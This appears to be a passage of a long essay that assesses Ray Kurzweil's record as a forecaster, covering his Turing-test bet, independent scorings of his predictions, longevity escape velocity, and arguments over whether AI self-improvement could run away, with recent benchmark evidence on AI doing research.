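Tests of ability are more direct evidence, but their results are very uneven. FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When its hardest tier appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version by September 2026.

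AI has also solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. In December 2026 an internal Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, by building a counterexample (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, 2026). At least in mathematics, such results refute Kapor's doubt that a machine could combine ideas in new ways as people do.

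*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on paid work by giving them real freelance projects and counting how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent managed 2.5 per cent. Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, which still fell short on nearly six projects in ten. The model also scored 49.1 per cent on a test of whether the maintainers of a software project would accept its changes.

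Physical tasks are difficult too. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid robot, and the best one succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Models also remain unreliable at inventing new research methods, which matters for Paul Allen's objection.

The contrast may exist because a proof is either valid or not, while clients often cannot fully describe the finished job they want. If so, Kapor's point about tacit knowledge applies better to work than to conversation. The speed of the improvement suggests that this difficulty is not a fixed limit.

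### When the forecast would count as true

On a loose reading, Kurzweil forecast that by 2029 a machine would pass an ordinary Turing test, in which members of the public chat briefly with a person and a machine. That happened in 2025. Anyone who said in 2002 that no machine would do this for decades was wrong, and Kurzweil deserves credit for the forecast, even though the machines were not built by copying the brain region by region.

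Kurzweil now uses a much stricter reading. He kept to 2029 in an interview summarised in TWiT's *Beyond AGI*, and again on the Moonshots podcast in January 2026, by which time the forecast was about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Countdown*, a summary of the January interview, reports that he no longer equates human-level AI with passing the Turing test, because passing requires matching only an ordinary person. AGI in his sense requires expertise in thousands of fields and the ability to combine insights from them. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes him as saying that 2026 would bring many things "that remind us of AGI", but that people would not be convinced until perhaps 2027 or 2028.

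Kurzweil has tightened his definition as the deadline approaches, whereas forecasters usually loosen theirs. The strict reading requires a single system to match experts in nearly every mainly intellectual field, including on long projects with vague instructions. A score of 41 per cent on freelance work is far below that standard. If the score kept rising as it did in 2026, models would reach the level of professionals well before the end of 2029. However, the remaining projects may be the hardest, and freelance work is only a sample of what experts do.

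The wager falls between the two readings, and its result could differ from both. Kurzweil might win with a machine that has ordinary abilities and no expertise, provided it can patiently imitate a person. He might also lose with a system that meets his definition of AGI, if its answers showed the judges more knowledge than a person would have or if its developers had trained it never to deny being a machine.

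## How Kurzweil's dated predictions turned out

Kurzweil's bet with Kapor has written rules, a deadline and a committee of judges. Most of his other forecasts are only a sentence in a book, with a year or decade attached. He has made hundreds of them, and published estimates of how many came true range from 7 to 94 per cent. Much of that gap comes from differences in how people counted.

### How to score a forecaster

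A fair test of a forecast sets the wording, the deadline and the judge before the outcome is known. The roboticist Rodney Brooks did most of this in *Predictions scorecard* on 1 January 2018, when he labelled each of his forecasts "by" a date, "no earlier than" a date, or not in his lifetime, which he defined as after 2049. A forecast of "no earlier than 2019" was wrong if the event happened in 2018. Brooks judges the results himself, but the labels leave little room for interpretation.

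An accuracy score also has to be compared with a baseline. Suppose someone makes ten predictions, eight of which nearly everyone already expects to come true. If those eight come true and the two bold ones fail, the forecaster scores 80 per cent for predictions that nearly anyone would have made.

Kurzweil's best-known successful prediction dates from 1990, when about two million people had internet access. He wrote that portable computers would soon connect wirelessly to international networks of libraries and databases. John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, replied in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010) that by 1987 the French were using almost three million Minitel terminals to book travel, shop and send messages. Kurzweil was right, but a well-informed person in Paris could have predicted much of this.

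### Kurzweil's own count

In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 that seemed to be wrong. Kurzweil answered that his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, contained 108 forecasts for that year, and that 102 of them, or 94 per cent, were correct or nearly correct. He had a point about the method, since a list of only the misses cannot show how often his forecasts were right.

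In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (October 2010), Kurzweil raised the number of forecasts he assessed to 147. He marked 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86 per cent, the figure his admirers usually quote.

Kurzweil used "essentially correct" for predictions he expected to come true within a few years. He defended the category with a story from a film he was making, in which a machine fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kapor wins the bet, but Kurzweil asks whose vision of the future was right, given that his critics think he is off by decades or centuries.

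That is a reasonable defence of his general outlook, but a weaker one of his dates. Kurzweil says he began studying trends because inventions usually fail through bad timing. Rennie pointed out that a company that had relied on his dates for self-driving cars or speech translation could have been in trouble.

Some of his marks are also generous. He had predicted that in 2009 people would create most text by dictation. He conceded that they did not, but marked the prediction partially correct because good dictation apps had just gone on sale.

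### Independent scores

In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI forecasting, split the same forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine of the eighteen people who offered to help did so, each working from a randomised list. They rated 42 per cent of the statements true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false. A separate group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, judged them more harshly. Armstrong called Kurzweil an "acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

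He repeated the exercise in 2020 with Kurzweil's 1999 forecasts for 2019, recruiting raters through *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*. 34 people rated 105 statements, and the results were much worse than before. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay on Kurzweil's record, gives the totals as 24 per cent accurate and 67 per cent false.

In *Futurist predictions*, the programmer Dan Luu assessed Kurzweil's forecasts for various years, working alone from a Wikipedia list. He judged 4 of the 59 he could rate to be correct, or 7 of 62 if three doubtful cases are counted as correct.

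| Judge | Forecasts for | Statements | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 1% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | – | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's second panel | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu | Various years | 59 | 7% | 93% |

"Right" includes "essentially correct" and "weakly true". The rows do not add up to 100 per cent where judges also used categories such as "partially correct" or "cannot decide".

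Luu objects to Armstrong's percentages because they pool all the ratings, although some volunteers rated far more statements than others. The 2009 exercise produced only about 500 ratings, or three per statement. But the results barely changed when Armstrong averaged them by volunteer. The objection is weaker still for 2019, when 24 of the 34 people rated every statement.

Luu prefers to average the judges' ratings for each statement, and only 3 of the 105 forecasts for 2019 then round to "true". This method is too harsh, because a statement's average rounds only to "weakly true" even when two thirds of the judges call it true and the rest cannot decide.

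None of these exercises measured a baseline. Armstrong wrote that even 30 per cent was much better than chance, but readers asked what chance would mean here, and nobody had a good answer. One reader suggested asking ordinary people which of Kurzweil's new forecasts they agreed with, then comparing the results ten years later.

By Luu's strict rules, Kurzweil is about average for a futurist, though the comparison is rough. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 per cent and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10 per cent. The programmer Steve Yegge, who wrote about his own industry, scored 50 per cent, and the economist Bryan Caplan scored 100 per cent, mostly by betting against other people's extreme claims. Futurists who grade their own forecasts do much better. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, Andy Hines rated 66 per cent of his 1990s forecasts correct and another 22 per cent essentially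 correct, a slightly higher total than Kurzweil gave himself.

### The same words, different verdicts

Kurzweil's prediction for 2009 was that "three-dimensional chips are commonly used", meaning chips with several layers of circuits. He marked it correct. Early in 2010 he told Anissimov that many if not most chips were already three-dimensional. By October he was saying this only of chips in image sensors and tiny mechanical devices, but he still marked the prediction correct. Rennie called the claim wrong. He cited a market survey that expected such chips to make up about 25 per cent of the memory market and 6 per cent of the rest by 2015, six years after the deadline.

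Kurzweil also predicted that people would use computer displays built into their glasses. He marked this correct because soldiers and some consumers had such displays, and he had never said they would be common. Luu marked it wrong because pilots were already wearing head-mounted displays in 1999. If a few specialist users are enough, the prediction was already true when Kurzweil made it and did not forecast any change over the next ten years.

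He also predicted that people would typically have "at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies", linked by a network. He marked this prediction essentially correct. To get close to a dozen, he counted the printer on a person's desk and suggested that each processor core could count as a computer. Rennie asked how many people carried a dozen computers, and how many of those computers were connected to each other.

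In all three cases Kurzweil relied on a loose meaning of an ordinary word. Luu has the opposite problem of grading too strictly. In 1999 Kurzweil forecast that neural networks and genetic algorithms (which improve programs by a process like natural selection) would both be in wide use by 2019. Luu marked this wrong because only neural networks were. But by then neural networks had become the basis of modern AI, which few people expected in 1999.

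Kurzweil's score also depends on how a judge divides his text into predictions. Armstrong's list treated as separate predictions that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil got one out of two right, and his correct prediction was that most roads would stay the same.

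### Genes, nanotechnology and virtual reality

In his 2006 article "Reinventing Humanity", Kurzweil described and dated three revolutions, in genetics, nanotechnology and AI. He wrote that society would feel the full effects of the genetic revolution by 2020, and that this revolution would virtually eliminate disease and greatly extend life.

This did not happen, and heart disease and cancer are still the leading causes of death in rich countries. The best evidence in his favour is the messenger RNA vaccines against COVID-19, which researchers designed from the virus's genetic sequence and regulators authorised in December 2020. Regulators approved the first medicine based on the gene-editing method CRISPR only in late 2023, for two inherited blood disorders.

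Kurzweil was cautious about cancer in the main text of his 1999 book, where he suggested that drugs that cut off a tumour's blood supply would help to reduce the disease. But Rennie noticed that an imaginary interviewer from the future then tells Kurzweil that such drugs have ended most cancers as a major killer, and Kurzweil replies that he had not been willing to predict that.

Kurzweil expected the most important breakthroughs in nanotechnology around 2025, with widespread and obvious effects by the mid to late 2020s. Whether he was right depends on what counts as nanotechnology. The 2006 article includes particles that carry drugs into cells, and the messenger RNA vaccines injected into billions of people use tiny fatty particles of this kind. But the article defines *full* nanotechnology as assemblers that turn information into physical products molecule by molecule, and it predicts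 billions of robots in the bloodstream by about 2030. At the end of 2026, neither the assemblers nor the robots exist, even as working prototypes, and whether such assemblers are possible at all is disputed.

Kurzweil wrote that an implant by the company MicroCHIPS could be on sale by 2008. It would release precise doses of medicine and might act as an artificial pancreas. The company did not publish its first human trial until 2012. People with diabetes did get pumps that adjust insulin automatically, starting in 2016, but these combine an ordinary pump with a glucose sensor instead of using the kind of implant he described.

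His predictions about virtual reality have been his weakest. In a 2005 talk he said that by 2010 computers would write images directly onto the retina and provide "full-immersion virtual reality". In the 2006 article he predicted that during the 2020s tiny robots interacting with neurons would produce virtual reality that included all the senses. Today's headsets do sight and sound well, but they do little for touch and almost nothing for smell or taste. The robots he described do not yet exist, and the decade has three years left.

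The volunteers who rated the forecasts for 2019 agreed unanimously on only five statements, all of which they marked false. These five were about virtual reality or the illusion of another person's presence. One was that a fully convincing tactile environment would be widely available, and another was that people would often prefer virtual contact even with a partner nearby. The statement they rated most accurate was that the human underclass would remain an issue.

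### Longevity escape velocity

Kurzweil predicts that medicine will soon add at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. Longevity researchers call this *longevity escape velocity*. Anyone who reached it in good health would stop getting closer to death from old age, though accidents and infections could still kill them.

The threshold is slightly lower than a full year of added life expectancy per year. Suppose that people aged 65 have 20 years left on average, and that 1.3 per cent of them die within the year. Those who reach 66 then have about 19¼ years left, not 19, because they have survived that year's risk. Medicine would therefore have to add about nine months a year to keep their remaining time from shrinking.

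In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that the annual gain would exceed a full year within ten years. His starting figure was about twice the actual American rate. Luu found that life expectancy was rising annually by about 0.2 years in the United States, 0.1 in its longer-lived groups and 0.3 worldwide, where much of the gain came from poorer countries catching up.

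He also changed his account of the past. In 2001 he called the growing human life span one of his exponential trends. In his 2010 review he said medical progress had been linear until then, because it depended on accidental discoveries, but would become exponential now that medicine was an information technology. He expected its methods to become a million times more powerful for the same cost in 20 years, which amounts to doubling every year.

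| Forecast made in | Escape velocity by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2011 | 10 |
| 2016 | 2029 | 13 |
| 2024 | 2029 | 5 |
| 2026 | About 2032 | 6 |

Luu complained that the date recedes by more than a year every year. That was true between 2001 and 2016, when it receded by 18 years in 15. It then stayed the same for at least eight years before it changed again. In Gefen (2026), *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*, Kurzweil bases the new date on his expectation that AI will search through millions of molecules and simulate biological processes that researchers now study slowly in laboratories.

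If escape velocity arrived in 2032, most people now in middle age could expect to pass 100, but the demographic evidence points against this. The demographer Jay Olshansky and colleagues studied some of the world's longest-lived populations from 1990 to 2019. Farrelly (2024), in *Nature Aging Analysis on Radical Life Extension*, quotes their main findings that gains in life expectancy have slowed since 1990 and that no more than about 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men are likely to reach 100. The biologist William Mair says in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024) that average life expectancy rose over the period but the maximum human lifespan did not.

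TIME reported that Olshansky explained this by saying that clean water, vaccines and better drugs have already added most of the years they can to life expectancy. Much of the large gain in the twentieth century came from preventing deaths among children and the middle-aged, which a society can do only once. Further large gains would need treatments that slow ageing itself.

Supporters of life extension accept much of this. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century* argues that past trends say little about the future, because medicine used to treat the diseases of old age one at a time and has only recently begun to work on their causes. Olshansky's team also calls radical life extension implausible this century unless someone markedly slows ageing, so their data cannot rule out a breakthrough.

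A treatment that slows ageing has to pass trials, reach many people and then keep them alive for longer than expected, which takes years. For the 2032 date to be right, effective treatments should already be in large trials. Gefen reports that most treatments are still in cell, animal or preliminary human studies, and that many target one disease rather than ageing in general.

### Computing, biology and 2045

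Kurzweil rated seven of the first nine health forecasts in his 2010 review correct and the other two partially correct, about the same proportion as in the review overall. But most of the nine were about computers in medicine, such as digital records, remote consultations and software that reads scans. His prediction about biology itself was that bioengineered treatments would reduce deaths from heart disease and cancer. Deaths did fall, by 19 per cent for heart disease between 1999 and 2006. He credited better imaging and new drugs, only some of which he called early bioengineering.

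A reader of Armstrong's results observed that Kurzweil tends to overestimate changes in hardware and biology, while his forecasts about software hold up much better. Speech recognition, live captions and translation apps became good around 2019, roughly when he had said they would. Chips made of carbon nanotubes, which he expected to dominate by then, did not appear. John Smart, who studies technological acceleration, had argued in The Futurist's *Technology and Human Enhancement* (2006) that biology was too slow, complex and well defended to improve nearly as fast as computers.

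A computing prediction that misses its date usually comes true soon afterwards. Kurzweil expected the best supercomputer of 2009 to perform 20 quadrillion operations per second. In late 2010 the fastest machine reached about an eighth of that speed, a gap that closes in three years if speed doubles every year. IBM was due to switch on a computer that met the target in 2012.

In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that life expectancy would be over 100 by 2019, but in the United States it was about 79. His computing forecasts can often fairly be called "essentially correct", but this one can't. Life expectancy also lacks the fast growth that can make up for a mistake in a computing forecast. At the 2001 rate of increase, 0.2 years per year, closing the gap would take about a century.

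The machine intelligence half of his 2045 forecast therefore deserves more trust than the half about people merging with machines. Software has done better than the hardware gave him reason to expect, since price-performance is about a factor of 100 behind his curve. *Halfway to the Singularity* describes the merger as a link between brain and computer with millions of channels. This needs surgery or nanotechnology that works safely inside a living brain, and those are the fields where he has been most wrong. Capable AI might speed them up, as Kurzweil expects, but it would have to do so well before 2045 for the merger to happen on time.

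A reader who trusts the direction of Kurzweil's predictions but not their timing could correct his date for the singularity in two ways. If he is always about ten years early, 2045 becomes 2055. If things take twice as long as he allows, the 40 years he gave in 2005 become 80, and the date is 2085. A reader can test which correction fits better by checking his 1999 predictions for 2019, which should come true by 2029 in the first case and only around 2039 in the second. His ten-year forecasts do not help, because both corrections move the 1999 predictions for 2009 to 2019.

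## Paul Allen's objection: does complexity slow progress?

Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 assumes that software will keep up with hardware. In October 2011 Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* that it would not. They called their article "The Singularity Isn't Near", after Kurzweil's book. Allen had followed the problem closely as the founder of a Seattle institute that maps the brain.

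### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves accepted that computers might keep getting faster, but argued that running existing programs faster would not produce a mind. That would take far more capable programs, which they believed nobody could write without a scientific understanding of human thought, and that understanding had barely begun. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* identifies three possible routes in their argument: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves expected none of them to succeed by 2045.

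Allen and Greaves argued that understanding would come slowly because of a *complexity brake*. As scientists look deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so each advance makes the next one harder. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their example from neuroscience: the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find, so understanding it "is getting harder as we learn more". Allen and Greaves thought evolution had refined each circuit separately, in which case explaining one region would help little with the next.

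Duplicating a brain would run into a similar problem. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight, because a programmer must also know how the parts work together. As for building a mind from scratch, the AI programs of 2011 were narrow and brittle. A chess program, for example, could only play chess. Allen and Greaves concluded that at the end of the century people would still be wondering whether the singularity was near.

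### The argument from the genome

Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil Responds* that Allen had apparently not read the book, since Allen's article cited only Kurzweil's 2001 essay. Kurzweil then disputed the idea that every circuit has its own design.

The brain has about 100 trillion connections. In Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, a 2001 reply to Lanier, Kurzweil had estimated that describing them would take a million times as much information as the genome contains. The genome holds about 800 million bytes, much of it repetitive. Kurzweil calculated that it could be compressed without loss to about 50 million bytes, and that roughly half of this concerns the brain. Many commercial programs are larger. The genome therefore has no room for a separate design for each circuit. It must contain a much smaller set of patterns, with rules for repeating them and wiring them up partly at random,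 and Kurzweil thought engineers could master a design of that size.

His estimate of the compressed total ranged from 23 million to 100 million bytes over the years, but the variation doesn't affect the argument. Science 2.0 objected that he treated repeated sequences as unimportant. The objection is unfair to the later version of his argument, because lossless compression records every repeat without writing it out in full.

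The argument refutes the claim that evolution designed each circuit separately, but it doesn't show that anyone will understand the design soon. The rules of Go fit on a page, yet people were still discovering how to play it well after more than two thousand years. The genome also works only inside a cell. Building a brain depends heavily on the physics of how proteins fold and how cells move, and the 50 million bytes don't include that information.

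Kurzweil also denied that software improves slowly. He cited a standard production-planning problem described in a report to the US president. In 1988 a computer would have taken 82 years to solve it, and by 2003 the time had fallen to about a minute, which is 43 million times faster. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms about 43,000. On this problem, then, algorithms doubled in efficiency every year, while hardware doubled in speed every 18 months. But the problem is well defined and has a single right answer, and mathematicians had worked on it for decades. The example shows that software can improve faster than hardware, which Allen and Greaves had underrated, but it isn't evidence about progress towards programs that think.

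### Lanier's bloated software

Lanier had made a similar objection in 2000, in his essay "One Half of a Manifesto", where he joked that a Windows crash would probably save humanity from the superintelligent robots. He focused more on programmers than on the brain. They did not seem to write much better software as computers got faster, and their programs grew slower and more bloated until they had used up the new capacity.

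Kurzweil answered with figures from speech recognition, a field in which he had built products. A program with a 1,000-word vocabulary cost $5,000 in 1985. By 2000, a program with a 100,000-word vocabulary that could recognize continuous speech cost $50.

Lanier and Kurzweil were talking about different kinds of software. Lanier meant large systems that many people build by hand, where each new part can interfere with the old ones. Kurzweil chose a task where a program learns from recordings and anyone can count its errors. Lanier was largely right about hand-built systems, but most of the progress in AI since then has come from programs that learn from examples and can be scored on their errors.

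### A route neither side expected

In 2012, a year after Kurzweil's exchange with Allen, a neural network from the University of Toronto won a major image recognition contest by a wide margin. Its designers trained it on 1.2 million labelled pictures, using two graphics cards made for video games. Today's language models follow the same approach on a far larger scale. Neural networks take their name and a few ideas from the brain, but people built these systems without first working out how the brain recognises a face or forms a sentence.

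Allen and Greaves were therefore wrong that software of this kind required an understanding of human thought. Cannon (2011) made that criticism in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, within a day or so of their article. But Cannon expected people to scan and simulate brains without understanding them, and that has not happened either.

On neuroscience, Allen and Greaves have the better record. Researchers published a wiring diagram of a roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986 and one of an adult fruit fly's roughly 139,000 neurons in 2024. Two points make a very crude trend, but they imply a doubling about every four years. At that rate, a diagram of the human brain's 86 billion neurons would arrive around 2107. A diagram also doesn't explain how a brain works. Biologists have had the worm's for forty years and still cannot fully simulate the worm, which is consistent with the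 example of the bird.

Kurzweil expected engineers to copy the brain's methods region by region during the 2020s, so he was wrong about the route too. But his genome argument has held up surprisingly well in another form, because the design of a language model is small and training supplies the rest. A few hundred lines of code can define and train a small language model, while GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion learned numbers, which take up about 350 billion bytes. He had told Allen that experience adds a great deal of information to a brain, and that the same is true of AI systems.

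Training also weakened the distinction between faster hardware and better software, on which Allen, Greaves and Lanier all relied. If a company can improve a program by training a larger version for longer, faster hardware leads directly to better software.

### How much harder do ideas get?

The complexity brake also applies outside brain research. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, measured something like it by comparing the growth of several technologies with the research effort behind them. The density of computer chips doubled about every two years from the early 1970s to 2014, but keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

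Over those 43 years, density doubled about 21 times and research effort about four times. Each doubling of density therefore made the next one roughly 14 per cent harder, and each doubling of research effort yielded about five doublings of density. In the American economy as a whole, the difficulty of finding new ideas rose much faster. According to figures from Bloom and his colleagues, a doubling of research effort yielded only about a third of a doubling in productivity.

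Allen and Greaves were right that progress makes further progress harder. But chips improved exponentially for decades because the industry hired researchers faster than the problems got harder. Runaway progress depends on whether AI can supply the extra research effort.

### When research feeds on itself

Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how much it can do on given hardware, and R the amount of research. A simple model is:

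growth rate of A = c × R / A^(1/r)

Here c is a constant. Dividing by A^(1/r) represents the complexity brake, since the better the software already is, the more research it takes to improve it by another 1 per cent. The number r is how many times A doubles for each doubling of research, which was about 5 for chip density and about a third for the American economy.

As long as people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Suppose instead that AI does all of it, on a fixed stock of hardware. Software that is twice as good then does twice as much research, so R is proportional to A:

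growth rate of A = c × A^(1 − 1/r)

As in the variations on Kurzweil's model of computing power, the outcome depends on the exponent. Growth slows if r is below 1, is exponential if r is 1, and is faster than exponential if r is above 1, until it reaches a physical limit. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Fourth doubling takes | Thousandfold improvement takes |
|---|---|---|
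| 0.5 | 8 years | about 1,000 years |
| 0.8 | 20 months | 25 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.25 | 8 months | 6 years |
| 2 | 4 months | 3 years |
| 5 | 2 months | 2 years |

A small change in r makes a large difference when r is near 1. Improving the software a thousandfold takes 25 years if r is 0.8 and six years if r is 1.25.

The writer Ramez Naam, whom Gwern quotes, argued for a low value with an example. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, he argued, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design only an AI 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. But the team had already designed something twice as intelligent as itself. Given the same time and twice the ability, the AI could solve a problem twice as hard, which under his assumption means designing a mind √2 times as intelligent as its own. Successive generations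 would be 2, 2.8, 3.4 and 3.7 times as intelligent as the team, never exceeding 4.

So Naam was right that there would be no runaway in this case, even though each machine would improve on the last. If each machine could build on its predecessors' work instead of starting from scratch, the ceiling would disappear, but progress would still be slow. In the equation, difficulty that grows with the square corresponds to r = 0.5.

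### Chalmers and Thorstad

Chalmers defends the argument for an explosion with his "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If this is true, each generation improves on the last by at least the same percentage, which roughly means that r is 1 or more. His argument also requires a method that its users can keep extending, and he thought machine learning would probably qualify. Copying human brains would not be enough, since a perfect copy is only as intelligent as the original.

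He anticipated the objection from diminishing returns. He argued that the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person is small on the scale of possible minds, but Turing helped design the computer and most people design nothing of importance. A slightly better mind might therefore produce far better designs. Even if returns diminish, a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have many of the same effects.

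The example of Turing is less convincing than it looks, because he worked when the basic ideas of computing were still undiscovered. The data from Bloom and his colleagues suggest that someone equally gifted who joined a chip company today would make a much smaller difference. The point about speed is stronger, because it does not require each machine to be more intelligent than the last.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024) that such examples fall far short of the evidence needed. The hypothesis claims that growth will accelerate over many generations of machines. Very few processes have ever kept accelerating through so many generations, so the burden of proof is on its defenders. He uses the findings of Bloom and his colleagues to argue that good ideas will run short, and adds that physical resources are limited.

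Thorstad also expects bottlenecks, because the parts of a process that nobody can accelerate limit its overall speed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If coding had been half the work of research and the other half went no faster, research would go only 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would no more than double its speed.

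Thorstad's last argument is that exponential growth in computing has produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. But whether gains look linear depends heavily on the scale. A 400-point lead in chess ratings means odds of about ten to one, so equal steps in rating multiply the odds of winning, and linear growth in ratings is exponential growth in odds. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that the problem is general. No scale for AI ability has units that always mean the same amount of improvement, as degrees do for temperature, so claims that progress is exponential or has stalled have no firm basis. This counts equally against Thorstad's argument and any confident estimate of r.

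### Algorithms in 2026

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the record of pretraining loss for the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage in building a language model, in which it learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Kaplan published the record because he wants developers to avoid "recursive self-improvement without human oversight", so he at least considers runaway self-improvement a practical possibility.

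Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms. Some of that progress does not appear in the loss, a measure of a model's prediction error. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. The gains came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results.

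METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates that the prediction error (loss) of OpenAI's models has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, without a matching acceleration in what the models can do. This could mean that each further gain in ability requires a much larger improvement in prediction, which would be a complexity brake. It could also mean that the tests miss some of the improvement. Researchers have not agreed on the explanation.

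Much of what counts as algorithmic progress may also come from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's public methods and public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. An AI doing research could help filter data but could not produce new human writing, so the split affects how far software could improve by itself. But Patel and Han's largest models used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶, and some methods help only at large scale.

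Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, works out what this means for r. A common estimate of r divides the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research inputs. In his example, a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and last year's algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, so efficiency appears to have grown 3.3-fold. But part of that gain exists only because the company also had more computing power, which would not increase during an explosion on fixed hardware. At last year's scale, the gain is 2.5-fold.

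Davidson made these numbers up and thinks the real correction is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months. But in his example, 2.5-fold is about a quarter fewer doublings than 3.3-fold. That would lower an estimate of 1.2 for r to about 0.9 and change the forecast from an explosion to a slowdown, so even a modest error matters if r is close to 1.

Some people see the start of runaway progress in the record of AI abilities. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of general capability began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. Anthropic's models began to improve faster in late 2025, and many observers credited AI agents that help write code. The blogger nostalgebraist is sceptical in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that opened in 2024, and argues that the earlier acceleration was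 mainly OpenAI's and coincided with its turn to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Anthropic may simply have made the same turn later. Each company sped up once, by about a factor of two. If AI's help were adding to the earlier gain, one might expect the frontier as a whole to have sped up twice, but it did not.

### AI systems as researchers

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) directly tested one part of research, choosing experiments and interpreting their results. A model proposes experiments on one of eight fixed problems in AI research, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs them on a single H100 chip. Each run may use up to 40 hours of computing. For comparison, they recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt on each problem.

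Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same results as the experts with 2.3 times less computing, though the uncertainty range is 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost an average of $282, against $9,123 for a human expert's. The models' efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before, but the quality of their final results still doubles only about every 15 months.

The tests also gave the models clear scores and quick feedback, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of two models fell by roughly half, although with so few problems this could be chance. The models also did not have to decide which problems were worth solving. A separate Anthropic test comes closer to this by having a model choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 matched the judgement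 of experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for other human researchers.

None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. Most used published methods or combined them. None of the human experts' submissions contained a new component either, so the result does not prove that AI cannot invent. Forty hours of computing on a set problem may leave little room for invention.

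*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which two models each had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a training method. The test compared their results with a recent human method, unknown to the models, in which an AI teaches itself from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of that method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques, and Claude Fable 5 achieved none. Newer models that probably knew the method from their training data still failed to match it.

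This is better evidence for a complexity brake, but it comes from a single problem, and the standard was high. The human method was published because it worked, and a human team starting from scratch with the same 3,000 hours might well have failed too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure, so a result based on models from one autumn may not stay true for long.

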